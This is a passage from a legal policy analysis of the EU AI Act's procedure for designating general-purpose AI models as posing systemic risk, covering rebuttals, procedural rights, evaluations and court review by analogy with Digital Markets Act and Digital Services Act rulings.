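The Digital Markets Act, which aims to keep digital markets open to competition, is the closest relative of the AI Act's procedure. It puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

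- it has had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states;
- the service has at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- it has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the conditions must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" in its notification that it is exceptionally not a gatekeeper. Article 52(2) of the AI Act repeats that phrase. If the arguments manifestly call into question the presumption that the company is a gatekeeper, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

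Companies have used these arguments successfully for ten services. In September 2023, when the Commission designated the first six gatekeepers, it accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without a longer investigation. It spent five months investigating Apple's messaging service iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and left all four out in February 2024. Later that year it also accepted the arguments for the social network X and for the advertising services of X and TikTok.

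The companies' rebuttals were much less successful for their most important products. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok, for example, and ByteDance lost its challenge in the General Court. The successful rebuttals mostly concerned services that met the numerical thresholds but were not an important route to customers. Bing had plenty of users, but few businesses depended on it the way they depended on Google.

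The Commission can also designate a service that does not meet all the numerical conditions. It designated iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, in April 2024 after an investigation of almost eight months. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and its number of end-users was close to the threshold and the Commission expected it to rise. The Commission also found that neither group could easily move to another system. In November 2025 it opened similar investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which it aimed to complete in about a year.

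### What this suggests for the AI Act

Rebuttals under the AI Act will probably work best for models that have passed 10^25 FLOP but are clearly behind the leaders. These models most resemble Bing and iMessage, which met the numerical thresholds but lacked the importance those thresholds were meant to indicate. A leading developer would have as little chance of a successful rebuttal for its best model as ByteDance had for TikTok.

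AI model providers may submit fewer rebuttals than companies do under the Digital Markets Act, though, because a successful rebuttal saves them less. Apple did not have to open iMessage to other messaging apps while the Commission investigated, because gatekeeper duties apply only after designation, and most of them only six months later. A model provider has to comply while it waits for a decision, and the AI Act sets no deadline for one. By the time the provider wins, it may already have paid for most of the testing it hoped to avoid.

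The iPadOS case suggests that the Commission will be careful about designating models under the Annex XIII criteria. It chose a service that was far above one threshold and close to another, and still took almost eight months to designate it. The equivalent in AI would be a model slightly below 10^25 FLOP that matches the leading models on most benchmarks, rather than a small model with one dangerous capability. But one case is weak evidence, and the Commission might act differently if a small model could hack hospitals.

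The ChatGPT designation suggests that arguments about legal categories can take longer than arguments about numbers. Under the AI Act, arguments over whether a model is "general-purpose" could cause a similar delay, particularly for specialised models such as ESM3.

The comparison is least reliable for detection, because training compute is harder to check from outside than turnover or visitor numbers. Competitors also have a stronger reason to help the Commission under the Digital Markets Act. Google and several European telecoms companies lobbied for iMessage's designation because it would have forced Apple to open the service to them. A developer gains much less when the Commission classifies a rival's model, though the rival does have to pay for more safety tests.

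Models also change much faster than platforms. An operating system will probably be in much the same market position after an eight-month investigation, but a model that matched the leaders at the start could be well behind them by the end, or its developer could have replaced it. If the Commission took as long over models as it did over iPadOS, many of its designations would concern models that few people still used.

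| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Outside check | How the definition is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The developer | No register or required audit; the Attorney General can seek penalties | By the legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The developer, which registers if it is large | Public register; hearing and penalty for failing to file | By the legislature; the office can recommend changes from 2028 |
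| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The developer, which registers if it is large | As in New York, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | By the legislature; the agency can recommend changes from 2029 |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Use in a listed field with a significant effect on life, safety or rights | The business, or the ministry if asked | Ministry investigations | The government can add fields by decree |
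| South Korea, large models | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | The business | Ministry investigations | By decree |
| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Commission, normally from the company's own figures | The Commission can use other data | By delegated act, to keep pace with the EU's population |
| Digital Markets Act | Company size and user numbers, or a qualitative assessment | The Commission | Market investigations, with evidence from rivals and customers | New legislation for the thresholds; delegated acts for the counting method |
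| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent capabilities or impact | The provider first, then the Commission | Commission evaluations and alerts from the scientific panel | By delegated act |

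## What procedural rights does a developer have before a designation?

Before the Commission designates a model, the provider has the right to comment, to see the evidence and to receive a reasoned decision. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions and has the same legal force as its treaties. The AI Act's designation procedure doesn't mention them, and the Commission has written detailed procedural rules only for other decisions.

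### What the Charter requires

The distilled model from earlier sections used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP and matched the leading models in independent tests. Suppose that by September 2027 the Commission has tested it too and wants to designate it under the Annex XIII criteria.

The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission takes any decision that would affect it adversely. Designation is such a decision because it brings the extra duties in Article 55. The Commission would have to tell the provider what it intends to decide and why, then wait for a reply, which can be in writing. The provider might answer that its training data contained the test questions, or that the Commission counted the business users of a different model. The provider knows these facts better than the Commission does, so hearing it also helps the Commission avoid mistakes.

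Access to the file lets the provider check the Commission's evidence, such as test results, complaints from downstream companies and the scores of the leading models. The provider needs those scores to argue that its own model is not equivalent, but some of the scores may come from confidential tests of competitors' models. Article 41 doesn't give the provider the whole file, because access must respect "the legitimate interests of confidentiality and of professional and business secrecy", as the European Commission notes in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

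The Commission must also give reasons for its decision. Reasons are especially important for a designation because Annex XIII assigns no weights to its seven criteria. The Commission should explain which tests it relied on, how close the model came to the most advanced models, and whether the number of users influenced the result. Listing the criteria and concluding that the model met them would not be enough.

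### Detailed rules, but for other decisions

The European Commission's Guidelines apply Article 41 to rebuttals. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, considers the reply and gives the provider access to the file. The Guidelines include no such steps in their paragraphs on designation, and their section on contesting a designation covers only reassessment, which comes at least six months after the designation. Article 52, in the Commission's edition, doesn't provide for a hearing before a designation either.

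A provider facing designation may not have said anything to the Commission yet, so it needs a hearing more than a provider that has already submitted arguments in a rebuttal the Commission is about to reject. The Digital Services Act handles this better, because the Commission must give a company ten working days to respond if it wants to designate the company's platform using data other than the company's published figures.

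The most detailed safeguards apply when the Commission is considering a fine. They are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

| Safeguard in the written rules | Rejecting a rebuttal | Designating a model | Fining a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the Commission's case | Draft decision | None | Preliminary findings |
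| Minimum time to reply | None | None | 21 days |
| Maximum length of the reply | None | None | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence |
| Access to the file | Yes, without details | None | Yes, with detailed rules |

Under the European Commission's regulation, the provider and its outside advisers have different access to the file. The provider receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents on the file in full, but they may not show them to the provider or tell it what they contain. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

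This arrangement would suit the distilled model well, because an outside expert could check the leaders' confidential scores and help draft the reply without disclosing the scores to the provider. But the regulation covers only evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, so the provider can't insist on the arrangement for a designation.

The legislators caused this gap. The AI Act empowers the Commission to adopt implementing rules on evaluations and fines, but Article 52 contains no such power for designations. A provider accused of breaking the law therefore has more written safeguards than one facing designation without having done anything wrong. Some difference is reasonable because fines are punishments, but the extra duties that come with designation could easily cost a small company more than a modest fine.

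Article 13 of the regulation may apply to designations. Whenever the European Commission sets a time limit under the AI Act, the article requires it to consider whether the people concerned can exercise their right to be heard. The Commission can extend the limit if the provider gives good reasons before the deadline. A provider given only three days to comment on a draft designation could cite this article, although the Commission might reply that the regulation does not cover designations.

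### Does Article 94 apply to a designation?

In the 1996 *Lisrestal* case, which concerned cuts to EU funding for training courses in Portugal, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must respect the right to be heard even where no rules provide for it. The Commission therefore has to hear a provider before designating its model, although Article 52 doesn't require it to. The general principle does not set a minimum number of days for the provider to respond.

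Article 94 of the AI Act might. In the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it applies Article 18 of the EU's product-safety enforcement rules, Regulation 2019/1020, to providers of general-purpose AI models "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), an authority must:

- state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order;
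- communicate it without delay and inform the company of the available remedies and their time limits;
- give the company at least ten working days to be heard beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.

If urgency prevents an earlier hearing, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision.

The argument against applying Article 94 to a designation is that it belongs to the section on supervision and enforcement, whereas designation belongs to Chapter V, which covers the classification of models. Article 18 was also written for national authorities that deal with unsafe products. On this view, the provider of the distilled model would have Article 94 rights if the Commission ordered it to reduce a risk, but not if the Commission designated the model.

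The better reading is that Article 94 applies to designations, though no court seems to have decided the point. Article 94 refers to providers of general-purpose AI models without limiting the type of decision, and Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order". The phrase "mutatis mutandis" accounts for the Commission not being a national authority. Article 94 also leaves "more specific procedural rights" intact, but this doesn't weaken the provider's case, because Article 52 gives it no more specific right to comment before a designation.

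The industry doesn't seem to rely on Article 94 either. *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, asks the Commission to write the hearing rights from Article 18 into its rules on urgent measures. That request would hardly have been necessary if everyone agreed that Article 94 already provided those rights.

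In practice, the dispute is about a few days and some formalities. If the Commission sent its draft on Monday, 6 September 2027, the provider would have until at least 20 September to respond under Article 18. Under the 21-day rule for fines, it would have until 27 September. If only the Charter applied, the Commission could choose any period that gave the provider a real chance to respond.

The urgency exception might matter more than the ten days. If the distilled model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, the Commission could have grounds to designate it immediately and hear the provider afterwards. But if a delay of three or four days would be safe, the Commission should offer a short hearing first, because a company has a better chance of changing a draft than a published decision.

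### Contesting a confidential test

Designating a small model will often depend on the Commission's own evaluation, and the provider may object before the testing begins. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model either to investigate its risks if it is already in the systemic-risk class, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information the Office requested is insufficient. The distilled model isn't in the class yet, so the AI Office would have to justify its evaluation as a compliance check.

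If the AI Office tests a model to check a provider's compliance, the obvious duty to check is notification, because that duty depends on the model's capabilities. But the provider could cite the footnote in the Guidelines that ties notification to compute, and argue that a capability test has no bearing on its compliance. The AI Office would then have to depart from the footnote or find another justification for the test. It could avoid the argument by testing the model through a service any customer can buy or, if the weights are public, by downloading the model.

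A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, which gives the provider something specific to object to. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand, but doesn't have to. The final regulation gives providers no way to contest the terms of access before they have to comply. PPC Land (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised the draft for the same omission.

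After the evaluation, the provider will want to check the results. The Commission has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a provider that saw them could train its next model on them. But a provider that learns only that its model scored 3 points below the leaders can't judge whether the test was sound.

The Commission can disclose a lot about a test without revealing the questions. It could describe the skills it tested, the number of questions, how many attempts the model had, the tools it could use and how the examiners marked its answers. It could also release a few questions that it no longer uses. If the provider suspected that some of the official answers were wrong, its outside experts could inspect the questions at the Commission's premises. The regulation allows this kind of inspection in proceedings that can lead to fines.

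Even the rules for fines leave some doubt about what a provider can see, because they exclude internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel from the file. The Commission might treat its test questions as an internal document, but it shouldn't be able to treat the results that way, because they are the evidence against the provider.

The provider may also lack its own records, because the European Commission can make it switch off logging where necessary to protect the test. Uuk (2026) supported this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Uuk was concerned that a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs for security and sometimes for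 legal reasons, and proposed controlled test environments that would keep the logs while protecting confidentiality.

Uuk is right about the danger of cheating, but a provider without logs can't show that the evaluators used the wrong settings. The Commission could solve most of this problem by keeping a complete record itself and letting the provider's outside experts see it after testing ends.

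### Objecting to an outside expert

The rules on outside experts apply to any evaluation under Article 92, so they also help a provider that faces designation rather than a fine.

CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no formal right to object to an expert. A provider might know, for example, that an expert has worked for a competitor or taken part in a lawsuit against the provider. The European Commission's final text allows providers to submit "reasoned observations" if an expert doesn't meet the criteria, and requires every expert to declare their interests. Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring this declaration.

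This right is still weak. The Commission "may" end the appointment if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. Meeting that standard is much harder than raising a reasonable doubt, and even then the Commission doesn't have to act. The regulation also sets no deadline for telling a provider who the expert is, so a provider could learn the name too late to prevent a problem.

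If an expert advised a competitor until 14 months before the evaluation, the Commission may consider or ignore that contract, because it must look back at least 12 months but may look back further. Uuk proposed much stricter long-term rules, including public declarations covering three years and a ban on working for a model provider for 12 months after the appointment. Until August 2028, however, Uuk would let people move directly from AI companies into evaluation, because there are so few qualified evaluators.

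CCIA Europe questioned whether members of the scientific panel would be impartial evaluators, because the panel also issues alerts. A member who voted for an alert about the distilled model could then help test whether the alert was justified. The provider could reasonably object to this, and the Commission could easily choose someone else from the panel of 60.

### What the Commission publishes

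Article 52(6) protects trade secrets in the public list of systemic-risk models but gives the provider no procedure for claiming that an entry contains one. A provider would struggle to present the name or systemic-risk status of a model already on sale as a trade secret. The reasons for the designation are more sensitive, since they could reveal how the provider distilled the model or describe a weakness that hackers could use.

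The procedure for fines would work here too. If the European Commission disagrees with a company's claim that information is confidential, it must announce that it intends to disclose it and give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the information, but must then wait at least another week before doing so. CCIA Europe considered the first week too short when many documents are in dispute. That week should be enough for a single entry on a list, and the second would give the company time to ask a court to stop the publication.

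Uuk wanted the Commission to publish more, including a summary of each evaluation's findings with trade secrets removed. The final regulation does not require this. A short public version of each designation would help other developers understand what "equivalent" means, and the Commission could leave out details of any dangerous capability.

### Duties that began before the decision

When a provider is designated under Article 52(1) for failing to notify, a hearing necessarily comes after its duties have begun. The provider could be commenting in 2028 on duties it should have met since 2026.

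Backdating the duties is fair for a model above 10^25 FLOP, because its provider knew the rule and could calculate the compute. If the duties began only with the designation, a provider would benefit from every month it delayed notifying the Commission. Backdating is much harsher below the threshold. The provider of the distilled model would have had to work out for itself when its model "matched" the most advanced ones, although the Commission had named no benchmarks.

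The hearing should cover the date the duties began as well as the classification. Suppose a model matched the leading models at its release in October 2026 but had fallen behind by September 2027. The Commission would need evidence of how it compared with other models in 2026, and the provider should be able to see that evidence and respond to it. The decision should state when the duties began and why. The Commission could avoid the problem by using Article 52(4) instead.

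If the Commission also wants to fine the provider for not notifying, an earlier designation might settle that the model was in the class before the provider gets the 21 days and detailed access to the file that apply in fine proceedings. It would be fairer to hear the provider on both questions together, with these fuller safeguards.

### The case for more procedure and the case for speed

The Commission consulted the public on its draft regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The draft concerned evaluations and fines, so the arguments apply to designation only by analogy.

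CCIA Europe argued in the most detail for stronger procedural rights. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, a period CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) also highlighted for the law firm's clients. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, citing the complexity of the technology and similar periods in EU competition law. It also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the 50-page limit, and to demand access to a model only as a last resort. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, objected that the broad list of access powers went beyond what legislators had agreed.

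However, CCIA Europe asked for tighter limits on who can see the file, because the file may contain source code and other trade secrets. Such limits mainly protect the large developers whose documents the Commission already has. A smaller company trying to prove that its model is *not* equivalent to theirs would often need wider access.

Uuk argued for strong powers that the Commission can use quickly. Failures in a model can spread rapidly to the companies that build on it and to their users, so Uuk supported urgent measures before the Commission opens formal proceedings and wanted them to remain available afterwards. Uuk also welcomed the detailed list of access powers because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes. But Uuk asked for longer evaluations of the most capable models so that testers have time to find hidden abilities. Others had few complaints about the draft's basic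 structure. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), for example, welcomed it as a "well-structured procedural framework".

The Commission raised the minimum from 14 days to 21 and kept the 50-page limit. It also kept its power to take urgent measures, which CCIA Europe had wanted removed. Uuk had asked the Commission to extend that power to the period after proceedings open, but it didn't.

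For designations, the case for a longer reply period is stronger than the case for speed. Extending the period from ten working days to four weeks would add only two weeks, while the Commission took almost eight months to designate iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act. If a model is dangerous enough for two weeks to matter, the exception in Article 18 lets the Commission decide first and hear the provider afterwards.

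Full access to the file could cause much longer delays, because the Commission may have to settle a confidentiality claim for each document. A reasonable compromise would be to give every provider 21 days, a draft decision and a description of the tests, and to open the rest of the file to outside advisers on request. The Commission could promise this in its Guidelines without new legislation, as it already has for rebuttals.

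## How would a court review a designation?

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The judges would decide for themselves whether the Commission had interpreted the law correctly, followed the right procedure and explained its decision. On technical questions, such as how capable a model is, they would normally overrule the Commission only if it had made an obvious mistake.

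The Commission does not appear to have designated a model under the AI Act yet, so no case about a designation appears to be pending. The best guide is how the EU courts have treated designations under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Commission has won most of those cases, but in June 2026 it lost one over Facebook Marketplace, and that ruling would help an AI provider challenging a designation.

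### The action for annulment

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenge a decision that an EU institution has addressed to it. The company has two months from the day it receives the decision, and the court's rules add ten days. If the Commission uses the Annex XIII criteria to designate the distilled model from earlier sections and informs its provider on 15 November 2027, the provider has until 25 January 2028 to go to court. Talks with the AI Office do not extend the deadline.

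The provider has to show that the Commission lacked the power to decide, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. Most complaints about substance allege that the Commission infringed EU law, which includes misreading the AI Act and getting the facts wrong. Giving inadequate reasons breaks an essential procedural rule.

If the provider wins, the designation is void from the start. But the court can't declare that the model is outside the systemic-risk class, so the Commission can correct its error and designate the model again if the facts still justify doing so.

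Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. A provider that lost an argument about benchmark scores in the General Court could therefore not normally reopen it. The deadline for an appeal is again two months and ten days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026), a press release on the Marketplace case.

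These cases are slow compared with how quickly models become outdated. The General Court ruled on TikTok about ten months after its designation, under an expedited procedure that its owner, ByteDance, had requested. The rulings on the online shop Zalando and on Marketplace came 28 and 33 months after designation. At the pace of those two cases, the provider of the distilled model would get a ruling between March and August 2030.

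### Does the provider have to comply in the meantime?

Going to court does not suspend a designation. The provider can ask the president of the General Court for a suspension, but it must show that it has an arguable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's.

On 9 February, the General Court (2024) refused to suspend ByteDance's designation because the company had not shown urgency. ByteDance feared it would have to disclose sensitive information about how TikTok profiles its users.

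In September 2023 the president of the General Court let Amazon postpone one of its duties under the Digital Services Act, which was to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and might suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law.

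An AI provider would probably fail for similar reasons. Judges rarely treat the cost of compliance as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A small developer might show such a threat, but it would still have to explain why the public should go two years without tests for dangerous capabilities. A provider would have a better chance of stopping the Commission from publishing a trade secret, because publication is irreversible.

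### Which decisions can a provider challenge?

The EU courts review only acts that have binding legal effects and change the applicant's legal position.

| Act | Can the provider probably challenge it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Yes | It imposes the extra duties or settles a dispute about them |
| Rejected rebuttal | Yes | It refuses to release the provider from those duties |
| Refused reassessment | Yes, if the request contained new reasons | A refusal that only confirms the old decision does not count |
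| Alert from the scientific panel | No | It is a step towards a possible decision |
| Guidelines | Not directly | They are not binding |

A provider that notifies its model without a rebuttal has no Commission decision to challenge, because its duties follow directly from the Act. To get one, it has to submit a rebuttal and have it rejected. If the Commission doesn't answer, the provider can formally call on it to act, and can sue for failure to act if the Commission has not taken a position within two months. The judges could find that the Commission should have answered, but they would not decide the rebuttal themselves.

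The rule on reassessment prevents a provider that missed the deadline to challenge its designation from getting a new deadline by asking the Commission the same question again. If the Commission refused to reassess the designation, the provider could argue only that the Commission had misjudged the new reasons, not that the designation was wrong from the beginning.

A provider also can't sue over a decision in its favor. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court declared Apple's legal actions over iMessage inadmissible. The Commission had already decided not to designate Apple for that service, so Apple had little left to win. Similarly, a provider whose rebuttal succeeds probably can't challenge the decision in court for describing its model as general-purpose.

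A provider can't challenge an alert or the Guidelines directly, but in challenging a designation it could argue that the Commission had relied on a mistaken alert or ignored its own Guidelines. The EU courts have long held that the Commission needs good reasons to depart from rules of practice it has published. That principle would help a provider that had relied on the Guidelines' footnote about notification.

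### Could a rival or a campaign group challenge a failure to designate?

A company can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns it "directly and individually". The Court of Justice has interpreted this strictly since the *Plaumann* case in 1963. The decision must affect the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else.

The browser company Opera passed this test when it challenged the Commission's decision to accept Microsoft's rebuttal for the Edge browser under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the judges accepted that Opera could sue but upheld the decision.

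PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) explains why Opera had standing. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show users a list of alternative browsers, and Opera would probably have been on it. Opera had about as many users as Edge, so being listed could have substantially affected its business. Opera had also answered the Commission's questions. The Commission complained that the answers were late and thin, but the judges did not hold this against Opera, because the law gives third parties no right to take part unless the Commission contacts them.

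A rival AI developer would find the test harder to pass. Designating a competitor's model makes the competitor spend more on safety but doesn't bring the rival any customers. The rival may also never learn of the decision, since the Commission doesn't have to publish the rebuttals it accepts.

If the Commission has never examined a model, there is no decision to annul. An outsider would have to sue for failure to act and show that the Commission had a duty to designate, but Article 52 says only that it "may". The meaning of "may" is disputed in a related context. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court found that a rule under which the Commission "may" open a market investigation gives it discretion. According to Schrepel's *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026), Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on ByteDance's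 appeal, thinks the same rule leaves the Commission no choice once a company has presented strong enough arguments. His reading protects a company from having good arguments rejected too quickly, but it would hardly help an outsider who wants the Commission to act against someone else.

Campaign groups have even less chance, because the EU courts generally don't let them sue on behalf of the public. Greenpeace lost on this point in 1998 when it challenged EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. Member states and the European Parliament don't have to show that a decision concerns them, so a group would have a better chance if it persuaded a government to sue.

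An outside organisation could also intervene to support one side in an existing case. When Amazon challenged its designation, the consumer organisation BEUC supported the Commission and a German e-commerce association supported Amazon (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026).

### How closely do the judges look?

The judges interpret the law themselves, including the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also check plain facts, such as how many business users a model has.

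EU courts give the Commission more leeway on complex technical assessments, where they look for a "manifest error". But in *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it is complete enough, and whether it supports the conclusion.

Procedure matters more when the Commission has this leeway. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled a decision about import duty on an electron microscope for the Technical University of Munich. The Commission had relied on a group of experts who lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, had not given the university a hearing and had not properly explained its decision. A provider could cite this case if the Commission relied on evaluators who knew little about the type of model they were testing.

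The EU courts can only uphold a designation or annul it, in whole or in part. They have more power over fines, because Article 101 of the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission fined a provider €6 million, the judges could change the amount to €2 million or €10 million if they considered that more appropriate.

### Rebutting a presumption: TikTok, Messenger and Edge

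ByteDance's case is the closest precedent for a rejected rebuttal, because the AI Act borrowed its wording on rebuttals from the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance met the numerical thresholds but argued that TikTok was an exception and not a gatekeeper. It said that most of the group's value came from its business in China, and that TikTok was a newcomer, smaller than Facebook and Instagram, whose users could easily go elsewhere.

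The General Court dismissed the action on 17 July 2024. TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook within a few years, and its younger users spent more time on it than on other networks. It had also kept growing after Meta and YouTube copied its short videos. The judges found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that could have changed the outcome.

They also set the standard of proof. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. Meta failed to meet this standard for its Messenger service in June 2026. It argued that 73 percent of people use more than one messaging service, but the figure covered only Germany in 2021. The General Court also refused to consider evidence that Meta had not given the Commission.

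Microsoft persuaded the Commission with its rebuttal for Edge, which compared the browser's usage with that of its rivals. Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59 percent for Chrome and 22 percent for Safari. PPC Land reports that the judges accepted this comparison even though Edge had a large number of users. The provider of an AI model could similarly use benchmark scores to compare it with rival models.

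The Court of Justice may still change the standard. Fifteen judges heard ByteDance's appeal in May 2026 (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). On 15 October, Biondi, a court adviser, recommended that they dismiss it. He would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require "genuinely compelling" arguments, according to Schrepel, who is critical of the law. But the court asked him to address only part of the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four in five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

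It is uncertain how well the standard would transfer to the AI Act. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the standard usually gets a longer investigation, which it can still lose. The AI Act has no second stage, so a successful rebuttal ends the provider's extra duties. The judges might therefore accept a stricter standard for AI models. But the Commission adopted in its own Guidelines the test of "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and it would have trouble defending a stricter one in court.

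### Attacking the threshold: Zalando and Amazon

Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations as very large online platforms, which follow from having 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando disputed its user count and argued that the rules were too vague, unfair to it and disproportionate. According to Courthouse News, the judges replied in September 2025 that some uncertainty is unavoidable because the concept of an active user has to work for many kinds of platform. They also found it reasonable to use a simple threshold.

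Amazon challenged the user threshold itself and did not dispute its number of users. A company can challenge a law in this way when it contests a decision that applies it. Amazon argued that online shops do not pose the same risks as social networks and that the stricter duties violated its rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and equal treatment. The General Court rejected these arguments in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). It accepted that the duties could be costly, but found that lawmakers had not made a manifest error in treating every platform of that size as a potential risk, since a large shop can also spread illegal products and content.

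Both companies planned to appeal, according to Euronews (2025) and SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). Neither appeal seems to have produced a judgment yet.

These rulings suggest that a challenge to the 10^25 FLOP threshold would probably fail. A provider could show that compute predicts capability less well than it used to, but lawmakers are allowed to use an imperfect number. The AI Act's threshold is also easier to defend than the one for platforms, because a provider above it can still submit a rebuttal.

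Apple's unsuccessful challenge over the App Store gives some support to the Commission's practice of treating all versions from one pre-training run as a single model. Apple argued that its app stores for different devices were separate services. Xinhua reports that the judges treated them as one because they all connect app developers with users. The case is only a loose match, because the judges grouped the app stores by their purpose, while the Commission groups models by their technical origin.

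### Why the Commission lost over Marketplace

Facebook Marketplace lets people sell things to each other, and the Commission could designate it only if businesses used it to sell to consumers. Many sellers used personal profiles, so the Commission needed a way to identify the businesses among them. It used Meta's internal category of "power seller", meaning someone who posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80 percent of them of the same kind. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022.

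On 31 July 2023 Meta limited Marketplace users to 20 listings per category a month, and to 5 for cars and property, so nobody could be a power seller any more. Meta told the Commission about the limits, but the Commission still designated Marketplace five weeks later. In its decision, the Commission called the limits "future" and noted that people with 20 listings "could still be considered business users depending on the factual circumstances".

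The General Court annulled this part of the decision for two reasons. The Commission had wrongly believed it only needed to look at the three previous years, when it should have assessed the service as it was on the day of the decision. It had also failed to explain how Marketplace could still have business users after the change. In court, the Commission pointed out that a user could still post 240 listings a year, but the judges replied that the decision did not contain this argument.

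The Commission had already ended the designation in April 2025, after further changes to Marketplace. Meta could continue its case because ending a designation affects only the future, whereas annulment also removes its past effects. This would matter to AI providers because many models will be obsolete by the time a court rules. A provider could still want an annulment to contest a fine or claim damages for the period when it had to comply.

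### When a method belongs in a delegated act

The Commission also lost a case about the fees that very large platforms pay for their own supervision. It based the fees partly on each platform's number of users, and set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. Meta and TikTok argued that it should have set out the method in a delegated act, to which Parliament and the Council can object.

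The General Court agreed in September 2025 and annulled the fee decisions. As eucrim explains, the method was a key element of the fee, so the Commission could not introduce it by a simpler procedure. The judges kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission planned to use that time to adopt a delegated act and new decisions (The Star, *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, 2025).

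An AI provider could make the same argument if the Commission used a fixed formula to decide which models are "equivalent" to the leading ones. The provider could say the Commission had bypassed the AI Act's procedure for adding benchmarks and specifying the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts. But the Digital Services Act *requires* the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, while Article 52(4) of the AI Act only allows it to specify the criteria that way. The Commission's decisions would be easier to defend if it assessed each model individually than if it applied the same unpublished cut-off to all of them.

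### An American comparison: MetLife

An American court was much less deferential in *MetLife v Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The Council, a group of US financial regulators, can designate a nonbank company for stricter supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016. The Council had promised in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but here it assumed the distress and denied that it had to assess how likely it was. It also assumed that other firms would suffer serious losses, without estimating how large. Finally, the judge found that the Council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

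The government appealed, but the Council dropped the appeal in January 2018, under the Trump administration, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. The other three designated companies also lost that status: GE Capital in 2016 after shrinking its business, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The Council has since rewritten its guidance more than once, but it does not appear to have designated another company under this power.

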